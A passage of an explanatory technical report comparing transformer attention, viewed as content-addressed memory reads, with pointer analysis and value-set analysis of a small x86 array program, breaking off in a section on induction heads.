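# Attention as content-addressed memory access, compared with pointer and alias analysis

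## Locations named by number and locations found by content

Pointer analysis is a form of static program analysis that works out, without running a program, which memory locations its pointers can refer to. Most analyses that follow data through a whole program build on its results. Attention is the operation that moves information from one part of a text to another in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models. Compiler research and machine learning both deal with reads whose locations may be known only at run time. A compiled program often calculates, as it runs, the address it will read next. An attention head, one of the many small units that carry out attention, calculates anew for each text which earlier words to read from.

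The problem matters to anyone tracing where a result came from. *Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables* (Balakrishnan and Reps, 2004) presents a method for recovering data flow in programs that lack reliable source-level information, such as worms and virus-infected code. It identifies explicit memory addresses and indirect addressing as the features that make such programs hard to understand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out to reverse engineer transformers, much as a programmer might reverse engineer a compiled binary. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and Elhage and his colleagues hoped it would help explain harmful behaviour in models and anticipate safety problems in later ones.

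### One load of each kind

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and the number of a cell is its address. The processor also has a few registers, small named stores that it can use at once. A load copies something from memory into a register, and a store copies something the other way. The short C program that Balakrishnan and Reps use as their example compiles to code for x86 processors, and that code contains these two loads:

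```
mov edx, [4]
mov eax, [edi]
```

The destination comes first, and square brackets mean "the contents of memory at this address". The first line copies the contents of address 4 into the register `edx`. This is direct addressing. The address is part of the instruction, so a reader of the code knows the location on every run without any analysis. The second line treats the number in the register `edi` as an address and copies the contents of that address into `eax`. The same instruction reads address 100 when `edi` holds 100 and address 140 when `edi` holds 140. This is an indirect access, a load or store whose address is in a register or in memory, not in the instruction. The address may also be computed as base + index × scale + offset. For example, a base of 1000, an index of 3, a scale of 4 and an offset of 8 give 1020.

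The number that ends up in `eax` depends on what the program had stored at the location (a value dependence) and on whatever put the location's address into `edi` (an address dependence). In the example program, the previous instruction loads `edi` from memory, so a full trace of the result has to follow both the stored value and the address back to their sources.

Some indirect accesses are easy to analyze. Compiled code usually reaches a procedure's local variables through the register `esp` plus a constant, as in `[esp+4]`, and the constant identifies the variable. In later work, Reps and Balakrishnan counted these accesses and those to global addresses as "direct" and reported useful information for close to 100% of them. Reads and writes through other registers mostly reach arrays and dynamically allocated memory, and in one study their approach gave useful information for only 29% of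 these reads and 33% of these writes.

### Pointers, points-to sets and soundness

A pointer is a variable whose value is an address. Dereferencing a pointer means reading or writing the location at that address. C uses an asterisk for this, and the expression `*p_array0` can compile to the load `mov eax, [edi]`. An analysis computes a pointer's points-to set, which contains the locations the pointer may point to. Two accesses may alias if they can touch the same location on some run, and they must alias if they do so on every run.

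An analysis is sound, in the sense of over-approximate, if its answer contains every location that can occur, even if it also contains some that cannot. Smaragdakis and Balatsouras (2015), in *Pointer Analysis*, give an example in which two methods each create an object and pass it to a third method, `id`, which returns its argument unchanged. Each caller can only get its own object back. The best-known family of pointer analyses, which goes back to Andersen's 1994 work, pools everything that reaches the parameter of `id` and assigns the whole pool to the result of both calls. The points-to set for each result then lists two objects where only one can occur, so the answer is sound but imprecise.

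Every interesting question about what a program does on all inputs is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. Some imprecision is therefore unavoidable, and a designer has to choose which way to err. A may-analysis over-approximates, reporting every fact that could hold and possibly some that never do. A must-analysis reports a fact only when it is certain to hold, so soundness means having no false entries. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a programmer who wants a warning for every field that could be left without a value might check whether each field's points-to set is empty. This check can miss such fields because a spurious entry makes a field appear to have a value, so the warning tool is unsound even though the points-to analysis is sound.

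### How an attention head reads

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. For each position, the transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer then adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. MLP layers work on each position separately. Only the attention layers, each with several heads working in parallel, move information between positions.

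Take a single head at work on position *i*, the reading position, into which it will write its output. The positions from which it can read are its source positions. In the language models at issue here, which predict text from left to right, these are the reading position itself and all earlier ones. From the residual stream vectors $x$ the head computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .$$

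The query $q_i$ encodes what the head should match at this reading position, the key $k_j$ encodes what source position $j$ presents for matching, and the value $v_j$ is what the head copies from $j$ if it matches. Training fixes the three matrices, and they are the same for every text. The attention score is the match between query and key, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

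$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of the read that comes from position $j$. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the mixture $o_i$ into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at $i$. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, describes the operation as a content-addressable memory, in which a cue retrieves an item by resemblance, without an address. He adds that the weights depend on the text, so which positions each position draws information from changes with the input.

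Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head reads is separable from what it copies. They call the weights that determine where it reads, built from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the QK circuit, and those that determine what it copies, built from $W_V$ and $W_O$, the OV circuit. In their thought experiment, the model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with the attention weights frozen. If the network has only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the only non-linear step is choosing where to read. The distinction between where a head reads and what it copies matches the one between address dependence and value dependence.

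Experiments on trained models support this. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave open-weight models short family histories such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then searched the stored keys and values for the few that tie a name to its place in the family. At the entries that supply Alice's name, they left the keys alone and replaced the values with ones recorded from another prompt, in which a woman called Daisy had that place. Asked for Beth's mother, the model now answered Daisy. Asked for Alice's daughter, it still answered Beth, because that question draws on entries they had not edited. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a coarser version of this method, exchanging whole sets of keys or values between pairs of prompts of equal length while the model produced its first new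 token. To their surprise, exchanging the values alone was enough to make models answer as if given the other prompt. Both experiments are interchange interventions, also called patching, in which researchers replace internal activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes to match.

Such edits separate a position's key from its value, which normally change together because both are computed from the same residual stream vector. Anything an earlier layer adds to that vector can change what a head copies from the position and whether the head reads the position at all. In a computer, by contrast, writing a new number into address 4 doesn't change the address.

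### A lookup worked by hand

Suppose the reading position is position 3, its query is (2, 0), and the three source positions have the keys below. To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and uses a single number for each value.

| Source position | Key | Value | Score | Weight | Weight with scores × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 10 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.998 |
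| 2 | (0, 2) | 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.000006 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 30 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

Each score is the dot product of query and key, so position 1 gets 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. Softmax raises *e* to each score, which gives about 54.6, 1 and 7.4, and divides each by their sum, 63.0. The head returns 0.87 × 10 + 0.02 × 20 + 0.12 × 30, or about 12.5 with unrounded weights. No source position holds this value, which is mostly the 10 from position 1 mixed with some of the 30 from position 3.

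Multiplying all the scores by 3, as a head with longer query and key vectors would, raises the first weight to about 0.998 and lowers the output to about 10.05, which is close to an exact lookup of position 1. The ratio between two weights is *e* to the power of the gap between their scores, so a gap of 2 gives a ratio of about 7 to 1 and a gap of 6 gives about 400 to 1. The software in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) multiplies every score by 9999. It uses hand-set weights to make a transformer carry out a given program exactly. Its keys and queries are strings of bits, and a perfect match beats any other by at least one bit, so softmax puts all the weight on the match, to within the computer's numerical precision. Exact lookup is thus a special case of soft lookup. Trained heads may come close to it or stay far away. Dhayalkar expects crisp retrieval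 where keys are nearly orthogonal and attention is sparse, but notes that learned keys are often not close enough to orthogonal.

If positions 1 and 2 then swap keys and values, position 2 gets the weight of 0.87, position 1 gets 0.02, and the output is still 12.5. The read moves with the content, which neither load in the x86 program does. If addresses 4 and 8 swap contents, `mov edx, [4]` still reads address 4 and returns a different number. The indirect load `mov eax, [edi]` also still reads the address in `edi`, whatever is stored there.

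In real transformers, "content" has to include position, because the network supplies position along with the token. Elhage and colleagues found heads, even in one-layer models, that mostly attend to the current or previous token regardless of the words. They explain that this can arise when the position signals are sine waves, because shifting such a signal by a fixed distance is the same as rotating it, and a head's matrices can learn the rotation for "one step back". Swapping two words doesn't change where such a head attends. Its closest analogue in x86 code is an access at a constant offset from a register, such as `[esp+4]`.

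A program that loads from an invalid address will usually crash, but an attention head returns a mixture of values even when no key matches the query. If the head in the example receives a query of (0, 0), every score is 0, every weight is one third, and the output is 20, the average of the three values. Bates had to add a "null" key and value to his construction so that an unmatched query would produce a default.

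### Known candidates, unknown reads

A program analyst must decide what counts as a location before listing the candidates. A machine with 32-bit addresses has about four billion of them, the same address can hold different variables at different times, and a single instruction that creates objects may run millions of times. The usual solution, as Smaragdakis and Balatsouras explain, is to represent everything that one such instruction creates with a single abstract object. Balakrishnan and Reps, working without variable names, group together the addresses between one statically known location and the next.

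Listing the positions an attention head may read takes no analysis. At position 50 the candidates are positions 1 to 50, for every head and every text. In pointer analysis this list would be a sound points-to set, but it is useless because it rules nothing out. Softmax weights are mathematically never exactly zero, so the head reads from all fifty positions on every run, and "may read" and "must read" are equivalent. A useful prediction must therefore concern the sizes of the weights, or at least which positions get more than some chosen share of the weight.

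Stores are simpler in a transformer than in a program. A program can write through a pointer, as the example program does with `mov [eax], edx`, and an analyst who is unsure what `eax` holds can't be sure which locations still have their old contents. In the plain must-analysis that Smaragdakis and Balatsouras set out, an analyst who knows what an object's field points to loses that fact at the next store to a field of the same name, unless she can show that the store goes to a different object. At each position in a left-to-right transformer, attention heads and MLP layers write only to that position's residual stream, so all the uncertainty about locations is in the reads.

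Writing is also additive, so what one layer puts into the stream stays there until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading information and writing back its negative. The position where the cancellation happens is always known.

The uncertainty that stores cause in a program can still arise when a transformer reads from earlier positions. Bates's transformer simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that rewrites symbols on a tape. Because the network cannot overwrite a cell at an earlier position, each step appends a new vector that records which cell the machine wrote to and with what symbol. To find what a cell contains now, the network must search these vectors for the latest write to that cell. It uses one attention layer for each bit of the step number, or seven layers for a run of up to 100 steps, and falls back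 on the original tape if it finds no write. The network thus finds the last store to a cell by selecting which earlier position an attention head should read.

Knowing one read is seldom enough to trace information back to the token it came from. Suppose a head in a late layer reads position 12. The vector there may contain information that an earlier head copied from position 5, and that head's choice of position 5 may have depended on something a still earlier head had copied. A full trace must identify each of these reads.

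### Token positions and feature directions

The comparison between networks and programs predates this report, and its best-known version pairs their parts differently. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) includes a table that matches a program's binary with a network's parameters, the processor with the network architecture, and the program's memory with the network's activations. It also matches a variable or memory location with a neuron or feature direction. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents an interpretable property, such as whether a word is singular or plural. Olah admits that features are hard to define well, and he prefers to think of them as the independent units that a representation breaks up into.

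A reverse engineer has to divide raw memory into variables before any instruction makes sense, and Olah argued that an interpretability researcher has to divide activations into features for the same reason. His table does not cover the choice of where to read, which is the concern here. Attention chooses between token positions, so in this comparison a memory location corresponds to a token position, and its contents are the residual stream vector at that position.

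The two pairings fit together if a token position resembles a record with several fields and a feature resembles one of those fields. Elhage and colleagues liken the dimensions of the residual stream to memory. They point out that each head reads and writes only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so layers can pass different information through the same position without interfering. The fields have no labels and need not line up with individual entries of the vector, since rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour. Pointer analysts similarly choose whether to track each field of an object separately or lump all its fields together. A trace that records only which positions a head attends to lumps the fields together, because it identifies the position that supplied the information but not which feature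 the head read there.

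## Value-set analysis on a small x86 program

Pointer analysis is easiest to follow in source code, where every variable has a name. Take three C statements:

```
p = &a;
q = &b;
p = q;
```

The first two lines put the addresses of `a` and `b` into the pointers `p` and `q`. The last line copies `q` into `p`, so both pointers end up holding the address of `b`. Andersen's analysis turns each statement into a constraint on points-to sets, and reads the copy as an inclusion, because whatever `q` may point to, `p` may now point to as well:

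$$a \in \mathrm{pts}(p), \qquad b \in \mathrm{pts}(q), \qquad \mathrm{pts}(q) \subseteq \mathrm{pts}(p).$$

The smallest sets that satisfy all three constraints are {a, b} for `p` and {b} for `q`. The set for `p` includes `a` because `p` points to `a` for a while and the analysis is flow-insensitive. It ignores the order of the statements and computes one set per variable for the whole program. A flow-sensitive analysis, which computes a set for each point in the program, would give {b} for `p` after the last line.

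Steensgaard's *Points-to Analysis in Almost Linear Time* (1995) replaces the inclusion with an equality. The algorithm starts with a separate class of locations for each variable and merges classes whenever an assignment may copy a pointer. The statement `p = q` merges the class that `p` points to with the class that `q` points to, so both pointers get {a, b}. The result is still sound, although `q` never points to `a` on any run. In return, the algorithm handles each statement once, and its running time grows almost linearly with program size, while Andersen's can grow with the cube of the size.

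Merging can also spread errors to variables that the program never assigns to each other. Shapiro and Horwitz (1997), in *Fast and Accurate Flow-Insensitive Points-To Analysis*, give the example `a = &b; b = &c; a = &d; d = &e`. Andersen's analysis finds exactly the four relations in the code. Steensgaard's merges `b` with `d`, since `a` may point to either, and must then merge their targets `c` and `e`, so it also reports that `b` may point to `e` and `d` to `c`. When Shapiro and Horwitz ran both algorithms on a collection of C programs, Andersen's was consistently more precise and, on some of the larger programs, much slower. They also proposed a compromise that sorts variables into categories, merges only within a category, repeats the run with different sortings, and intersects the results. The intersection is safe because every run over-approximates, so a pointer can't point to a target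 that any run leaves out.

Compilers use the slower method too. *On the Importance of Points-To Analysis and Other Memory Disambiguation Methods* (Ghiya, Lavery and Sehr, 2001) describes an Intel compiler that runs Andersen's analysis with two shortcuts to reduce its cubic running time. To decide whether it may swap a load and a store, the compiler first tries quick checks, such as whether the program ever takes a variable's address. It intersects the sets of locations that the two instructions may access only if these checks fail.

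### Why exact answers are impossible

No algorithm can decide in general whether two pointers will ever be aliases. If a program performs an arbitrary computation and then executes `p = q`, whether the pointers become aliases depends on whether the computation finishes, which is undecidable. *On the Complexity of Flow-Sensitive Data Flow Analyses* explains that analysts usually avoid this problem by assuming that either branch of any conditional can run.

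Landi proved in 1992 that aliasing remains undecidable even so, for languages with if statements, loops, dynamic storage and recursive data structures such as linked lists. Such programs can build chains of cells of any length, and the shapes of these chains can encode an unbounded search. No algorithm can decide for every program whether two expressions may alias, and for must-alias no procedure can even list exactly the true cases. *The undecidability of aliasing* (Ramalingam, 1994) gave simpler proofs of both results. One path on which two pointers meet proves that they may alias, and a search through longer and longer paths will find such a path if it exists. A must-alias claim covers all paths, so no single path can prove it.

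### The program and its memory

Machine code has no named variables, and any number in a register could be an address. The example that Balakrishnan and Reps analyze fills an array of ten four-byte integers, `a`. It copies the global variable `part1Value`, which is 0, into the first five elements and `part2Value`, which is 1, into the last five, and then returns the first element. Compiled, it has 18 instructions:

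```
 1      sub esp, 44        ; reserve 44 bytes on the stack
 2      lea eax, [esp+4]   ; eax = address of a[0]
 3      lea ebx, [esp+24]  ; ebx = address of a[5]
 4      mov [esp+0], eax   ; keep a copy of a[0]'s address
 5      mov ecx, 0         ; start the loop counter
 6  L1: mov edx, [4]       ; fetch part1Value
 7      mov [eax], edx     ; write it to the first half
 8      mov edx, [8]       ; fetch part2Value
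 9      mov [ebx], edx     ; write it to the second half
10      add eax, 4         ; next element, first half
11      add ebx, 4         ; next element, second half
12      inc ecx            ; count this pass
13      cmp ecx, 5         ; five passes yet?
14      jl  L1             ; if fewer, go round again
15      mov edi, [esp+0]   ; get the copy of a[0]'s address
16      mov eax, [edi]     ; load a[0] as the result
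17      add esp, 44        ; release the stack space
18      retn               ; go back to the caller
```

The instruction `lea` computes an address without reading memory. Instructions 7, 9 and 16 are harder to analyze because they access memory through `eax`, `ebx` and `edi`. The program takes no input, so a single run would reveal every address it uses. An analyst needs a method that also works when the input varies, and this example is small enough to show each step of such a method.

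Balakrishnan and Reps's value-set analysis computes an over-approximation of the values that each register and each piece of memory can hold at each point in the program. It first divides memory into regions, with one region for global data, one for each procedure's stack frame (the block of stack that holds its local variables) and one for each instruction that allocates heap memory. An address is then a region plus an offset. The stack pointer `esp` has offset 0 in the frame of `main` when the procedure starts, and offset −44 after instruction 1.

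The analysis approximates variables by cutting each region at every fixed address and every fixed offset from `esp` that appears in the code. Balakrishnan and Reps call each piece an a-loc, short for abstract location. Registers are a-locs too.

| A-loc | Region and offsets | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| mem_4 | global, 4 to 7 | `part1Value` |
| mem_8 | global, 8 to 11 | `part2Value` |
| var_44 | frame of `main`, −44 to −41 | the copy of `a[0]`'s address |
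| var_40 | frame of `main`, −40 to −21 | `a[0]` to `a[4]` |
| var_20 | frame of `main`, −20 to −1 | `a[5]` to `a[9]` |
| ret_main | frame of `main`, from 0 | the return address |

The array falls into two a-locs only because instruction 3 uses the address `[esp+24]`. If the compiler had computed the second pointer as `eax` plus 20, the whole array would be one a-loc, and the analysis would lose the result below, which depends on telling the halves apart. Because of this sensitivity, Balakrishnan (2007), in *WYSINWYX*, refined the a-locs by looking at how programs use memory. On average, this correctly identified over 88% of local variables and over 89% of the fields of heap objects. The older technique found 83% of the local variables and none of the heap fields.

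### Sets of addresses with a stride

The analysis represents a set of offsets as a strided interval, written $s[l,u]+d$, which stands for the numbers $s \times z + d$ for every integer $z$ from $l$ to $u$. For example, $4[0,4]-40$ is the set {−40, −36, −32, −28, −24}, the offsets of the first five array elements. When a set doesn't fit this pattern exactly, the analysis uses a larger strided interval that contains it. The set {1, 3, 5, 9} becomes $2[0,4]+1$, which also contains 7.

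The stride prevents false alarms about misaligned loads that never happen. Suppose variable `x` starts at address 1000, variable `y` starts at 1004, and a pointer holds one of these two addresses. An ordinary interval from 1000 to 1004 also includes 1001, and a four-byte load from 1001 returns three bytes of `x` and one byte of `y`. Those bytes could form an address that the program never computed, so an analysis with plain intervals would have to assume that the loaded value could be anything. A strided interval with a stride of 4 contains only 1000 and 1004.

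A value-set has one strided interval per region. Ordinary numbers share the interval for global data, because the number 4 and the global address 4 are identical in machine code. Balakrishnan and Reps track numbers and addresses together for this reason, and because compiled code routinely does arithmetic on addresses.

### Loads, stores and two kinds of update

For each type of instruction, a transfer function takes the value-sets before the instruction and returns those after it. Adding a constant shifts every element of a set. For loads and stores, the analysis also compares the set of possible addresses with the table of a-locs and lists the a-locs that the access could cover completely and those it could cover only partly.

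A load returns the union of the value-sets of the a-locs it completely covers. If it covers any a-loc only partly, the result is ⊤, meaning "any value". Instruction 15 reads exactly the four bytes of `var_44`, so `edi` receives that a-loc's value-set.

If a store's address set contains exactly one a-loc and the store covers it completely, the analysis makes a strong update, replacing the old value-set with the new one. Instruction 4 is such a store, and afterwards `var_44` holds only offset −40 in the frame of `main`. In other cases the analysis makes a weak update, which adds the new values to the old ones because the old contents may have survived. A-locs that the store may cover only in part become ⊤.

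The analysis also cannot make a strong update when the a-loc is in the heap or the procedure is recursive, because one a-loc then stands for several objects at run time and a store changes only one of them. Weak updates make the results for heap objects imprecise, because their fields keep all their earlier possible values. In his 2007 thesis, Balakrishnan separates the newest object created by each allocation instruction from the older ones, which makes strong updates to the newest object possible. With this change, his tool resolved on average 60% of the virtual-function calls in C++ programs, which are calls whose target the program reads from an object.

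Instruction 7 writes four bytes into `var_40`, which is 20 bytes long. Because the write covers only part of the a-loc, the analysis sets the contents of the whole a-loc to ⊤, and instruction 16 then loads ⊤. The analysis therefore cannot determine that the program returns 0. It can still identify which store supplied the result, because that requires only the addresses.

### The loop and the return address

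Two paths lead to L1, one from the code above it and one from the end of the loop. The analysis takes the union of the value-sets from both paths and repeats until they stop changing. The table shows what would happen at L1 if the analysis did nothing else.

| Visit to L1 | Offsets in `eax` | Values in `ecx` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | 0 |
| 2 | $4[0,1]-40$ | 0 to 1 |
| 5 | $4[0,4]-40$ | 0 to 4 |
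| 6 | $4[0,5]-40$ | 0 to 4 |
| 11 | $4[0,10]-40$ | 0 to 4 |

The set for the counter `ecx` stops growing because control returns to L1 only when `ecx` is below 5, and the analysis intersects the set with that condition. No such condition limits the set for `eax`, and the analysis does not track that the two registers change together. On the sixth visit the set for `eax` extends into the second half of the array, and on the eleventh it contains offset 0, where the return address is. The set would keep growing indefinitely.

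Widening makes the process stop. If a bound has moved between one visit and the next, the analysis sets it to infinity to cover any further movement. Widening $4[0,1]$ with respect to $4[0,2]$ gives $4[0,\infty]$. The analysis of the array program then converges, and at instruction 7 the value-set of `eax` is $4[0,\infty]-40$.

The analysis is sound, but it concludes that the store at instruction 7 may touch `var_40`, `var_20` and `ret_main`. A stack-smashing attack takes control of a program by overwriting a return address, so this harmless loop looks like an attack. Balakrishnan and Reps point out that most loops over arrays would look this way if the analysis could not relate the pointer to the loop counter.

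Their remedy is a separate, earlier analysis, an algorithm by Müller-Olm and Seidl that finds affine relations among registers. These are equations with integer coefficients that hold every time control reaches a given point. At instruction 14 it finds

$$\texttt{eax} = \texttt{esp} + 4 \times \texttt{ecx} + 4.$$

After one pass, for instance, `ecx` is 1 and `eax` is −44 + 4 + 4 = −36. When control returns to L1, `ecx` is at most 4 and `esp` is −44, so value-set analysis can substitute these into the equation:

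$$\texttt{eax} = -44 + 4 \times [0,4] + 4 = 4[0,4]-40.$$

The largest offset is now −24, and a four-byte store there ends at −21, the last byte of `var_40`. The same calculation for `ebx`, which is always 20 greater, gives $4[0,4]-20$, and the last store ends at −1, just below the return address.

The relation can also limit widening. If the loop condition implies that a value is at most 28, limited widening extends $3[0,3]+5$ to $3[0,7]+5$, whose largest member is 26, instead of to infinity.

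The affine analysis covers only the eight x86 registers, so it helps here because the optimizer kept both the pointers and the counter in registers. Balakrishnan and Reps note that optimized code is often easier to analyze for this reason. The analysis also does not help with a loop that stops on some other condition, such as reaching a zero byte at the end of a string. The upper bound then stays infinite, which is safe but makes the loop look like a possible attack again.

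### Which store supplied the result

With these value-sets the analysis can trace the value that instruction 16 loads. Instruction 4 sets `var_44` to offset −40, and instruction 15 loads that offset into `edi`, which instruction 16 uses as its address. The two stores in the loop can't change `var_44`, because it lies below their lowest offsets, −40 and −20. So `edi` holds −40 exactly, and instruction 16 reads from `var_40`. Instruction 7 writes to that a-loc, while instruction 9 writes only at −20 and above. The final load therefore depends on the store at instruction 7, not the one at instruction 9.

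This conclusion does not depend on the affine relation, because it follows from the lower bounds, and widening pushed only the upper bounds to infinity. The affine relation matters for the return address, where an upper bound is necessary.

The backward slice of an instruction is the set of all instructions that can affect it, and tracing a program's output to its sources amounts to computing one. The slice for instruction 16 contains instructions 1, 2, 4 and 15, which produce the address, and instructions 6 and 7, which supply the value. It also contains instruction 10, which moves the pointer that 7 writes through, and instructions 5, 12, 13 and 14, which control how many times the store runs. Including 16 itself, the slice has 12 of the 18 instructions. It excludes everything that concerns only the second half of the array. A tool that analyzes C source code and treats an array as a single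 object could not exclude those instructions, so it would compute a larger slice.

Balakrishnan and Reps compare this result with two earlier methods for machine code that track values only in registers. The two methods fail in opposite ways when instruction 15 loads `edi` from memory.

| Method | Treatment of `edi` after the load | Slice for instruction 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Value-set analysis (2004) | offset −40 in the frame of `main` | 12 instructions, with 7 and without 9 |
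| Debray, Muth and Weippert (1998) | any address, so `[edi]`, `[eax]` and `[ebx]` may all alias | the whole program |
| Cifuentes and Fraboulet (1997) | assumes that memory accesses do not alias | 16, 15, 4, 2 and 1 |

The method of Debray and his colleagues is sound, but its answer does not narrow anything down. Cifuentes and Fraboulet's slice is short, but it is wrong because it omits the value dependence, including the store that wrote the number the program returns. It contains only the address dependence, from the first stack adjustment to the load of `edi`. Someone checking a suspicious program with this slice would see where in memory the result came from but not which instruction wrote it there.

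### What changes on real programs

The array program shows value-set analysis at its best. On six real programs, Balakrishnan and Reps compared it with a crude version that assumes a value loaded from memory could be anything. They counted the dependences each version found between instructions, where a lower count means fewer spurious dependences. For the search tool `grep`, the count fell from 217,003 with the crude version to 201,584 with the full one, or about 7%. For the compiler `gcc`, it fell by less than 1%, leaving almost six million dependences. Running times were moderate for the period. The largest program, the Windows help viewer with about 108,000 instructions, took about 50 minutes, including the affine analysis.

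Some of the remaining imprecision came from procedure calls. The 2004 implementation pooled the arguments from all of a procedure's callers, the same shortcut that gave the method `id` two possible results in the previous section. Indirect jumps are a more serious problem. In the instruction `jmp 1000[eax*4]`, the processor reads the address to jump to from a table at address 1000, so an analyst needs the possible values of `eax` to know which code can run. If `eax` is between 0 and 9, the destinations are in the ten table entries at 1000, 1004, ..., 1036. But the values in `eax` depend on which code has run, so the analysis adds newly discovered paths as it goes. When it can't narrow a jump down, it warns the user and continues without adding any paths, so the sets it computes may be too small.

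Balakrishnan and Reps chose to issue such warnings because they doubted that a fully sound tool would be useful in practice. The warnings cover situations that threaten soundness, including self-modifying code and possible writes past the end of a region. After a warning, the analysis continues as if nothing were wrong, and the user must find out whether the alarm was false. The prototype also ignored the effects of library functions. Researchers have since built value-set analysis into binary-analysis frameworks such as BAP and angr, and a later section covers the measured accuracy of angr and similar tools.

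### A machine-checked version

Verbeek, Shokri and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Binary-level Pointer Analysis*, aimed to remove this dependence on the user's judgement. They found that about 28% of the instructions in typical programs for x86-64, the 64-bit successor of the processors above, write to memory. In principle, a single write with an unknown destination could overwrite anything, including the address of the next code to run. Their analysis describes each write's destination in one of three ways, using a less precise description when a more precise one fails.

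The most precise domain lists the possible computations of the address, such as "the initial stack pointer minus 8". The middle domain records only a base, such as "somewhere in the heap block from this call to `malloc`". The coarsest records only the inputs to the computation, such as "the initial value of register `rdx` and a character from the keyboard". An analyst using the coarsest domain knows what influenced the address but not the address itself, much as someone might know which earlier tokens shape an attention head's query without knowing where the head reads.

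These domains do not use widening. Each holds a set of descriptions with a maximum size (10 for computations, 5 for bases, 250 for inputs), and a set that exceeds its limit becomes "any value". On a 64-bit version of the array program, the most precise domain would probably exceed its limit of 10 for `eax`, because it lists addresses individually, with no stride and no link to the loop counter. The middle domain would then place the store somewhere in the frame of `main`. Verbeek and colleagues give local pointers into arrays as a typical case where only the base is available.

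Their main contribution is the proof. They wrote the algorithm and its correctness argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. If $\gamma(\sigma)$ is the set of actual machine states that an abstract description $\sigma$ covers, their first theorem is

$$s \in \gamma(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{step}(s) \in \gamma(\overline{\mathrm{step}}(\sigma)).$$

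If the description covers the machine's state before an instruction, the updated description covers the state after it. In the array program, if the set for `eax` contains its true address before instruction 10, then adding 4 to every element gives a set that contains the true address afterwards. A second theorem extends this to the whole program, so the description stored for each instruction covers every state the program can reach there. Both theorems hold for any domain that satisfies 26 conditions, for example that joining two descriptions never loses a state that either of them covered.

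Verbeek and colleagues reimplemented the verified algorithm in Haskell for their experiments, so the proof assistant did not check the program that produced the numbers. They ran it on binaries with about 1.4 million instructions in total, including the text editor vim, which took under five minutes. As an independent test, they recorded where running programs wrote to memory, and every observed write was within the predicted destinations.

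Precision varied more. The most precise domain described 85.22% of memory writes and the middle one another 0.95%. For the remaining writes, about one in seven, the analysis could determine only the inputs to the address. Passing information from callers to the procedures they call let the analysis identify the target of an indirect call in 135 cases where the call went through a function pointer from elsewhere in the program.

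Verbeek and colleagues also tested whether the analysis was precise enough to show that a function leaves its return address and the important saved data in its stack frame intact, the property that widening put in doubt for the array program. They report success for 99.6% of the roughly 8,100 functions. This includes 5.41% for which the analysis could not resolve every indirect jump or call, so the result covers only the paths it could follow. The result is complete for the other 94.2%. The analysis failed for 32 functions, typically ones that change the stack pointer in complicated ways.

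The guarantee also depends on assumptions about which parts of memory are separate. Verbeek and colleagues list these assumptions so that users can change them. They call some necessary, such as the assumption that a pointer into the heap never reaches the stack, arguing that a write with a wild offset would either crash the program or land somewhere harmless. They call others only desirable, such as the assumption that a function's arguments don't point into its own stack frame. Without this assumption, any function that writes through a pointer from its caller could in principle overwrite its own return address. They class the separation of different heap blocks as necessary, but add that it is only desirable if an attacker may exploit heap overflows, which are common.

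Verbeek and colleagues also assume that the result of a partly overlapping load is not a pointer, whereas Balakrishnan and Reps treat it as ⊤. Strided intervals help to avoid such misaligned reads. Verbeek and colleagues also exclude multithreaded programs, and their second theorem covers only states that the program reaches through jumps and calls that the analysis resolved. In the 5.41% of functions with unresolved jumps or calls, a write in code that the analysis never visited could still overwrite the return address.

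## Induction heads: an addressing rule read from the weights

Value-set analysis works from a program's instructions without running the program. A transformer's counterpart to those instructions is its trained weights, and Elhage and colleagues tried to read from them where attention heads would attend. To make this feasible, they used small models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. Some heads in the two-layer models, which they named induction heads, continue repeated sequences. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and copies the token that followed it. The weights contain the rule for selecting the source position, and the text determines which position satisfies it.

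### The vocabulary table

The models typically had 12 heads per layer, residual stream vectors of 768 numbers, and queries, keys and values of 64. Substituting the formulas for query and key into the attention score, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, puts the QK and OV circuits into matrix form:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

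Here $h_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$. Both matrices are 768 by 768.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, $x_j$ is simply the token's embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token. Let $t_j$ be a list with a 1 in the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and let the matrix $W_E$ contain all the embeddings, so that $x_j = W_E t_j$. The score, apart from any effect of position, is then

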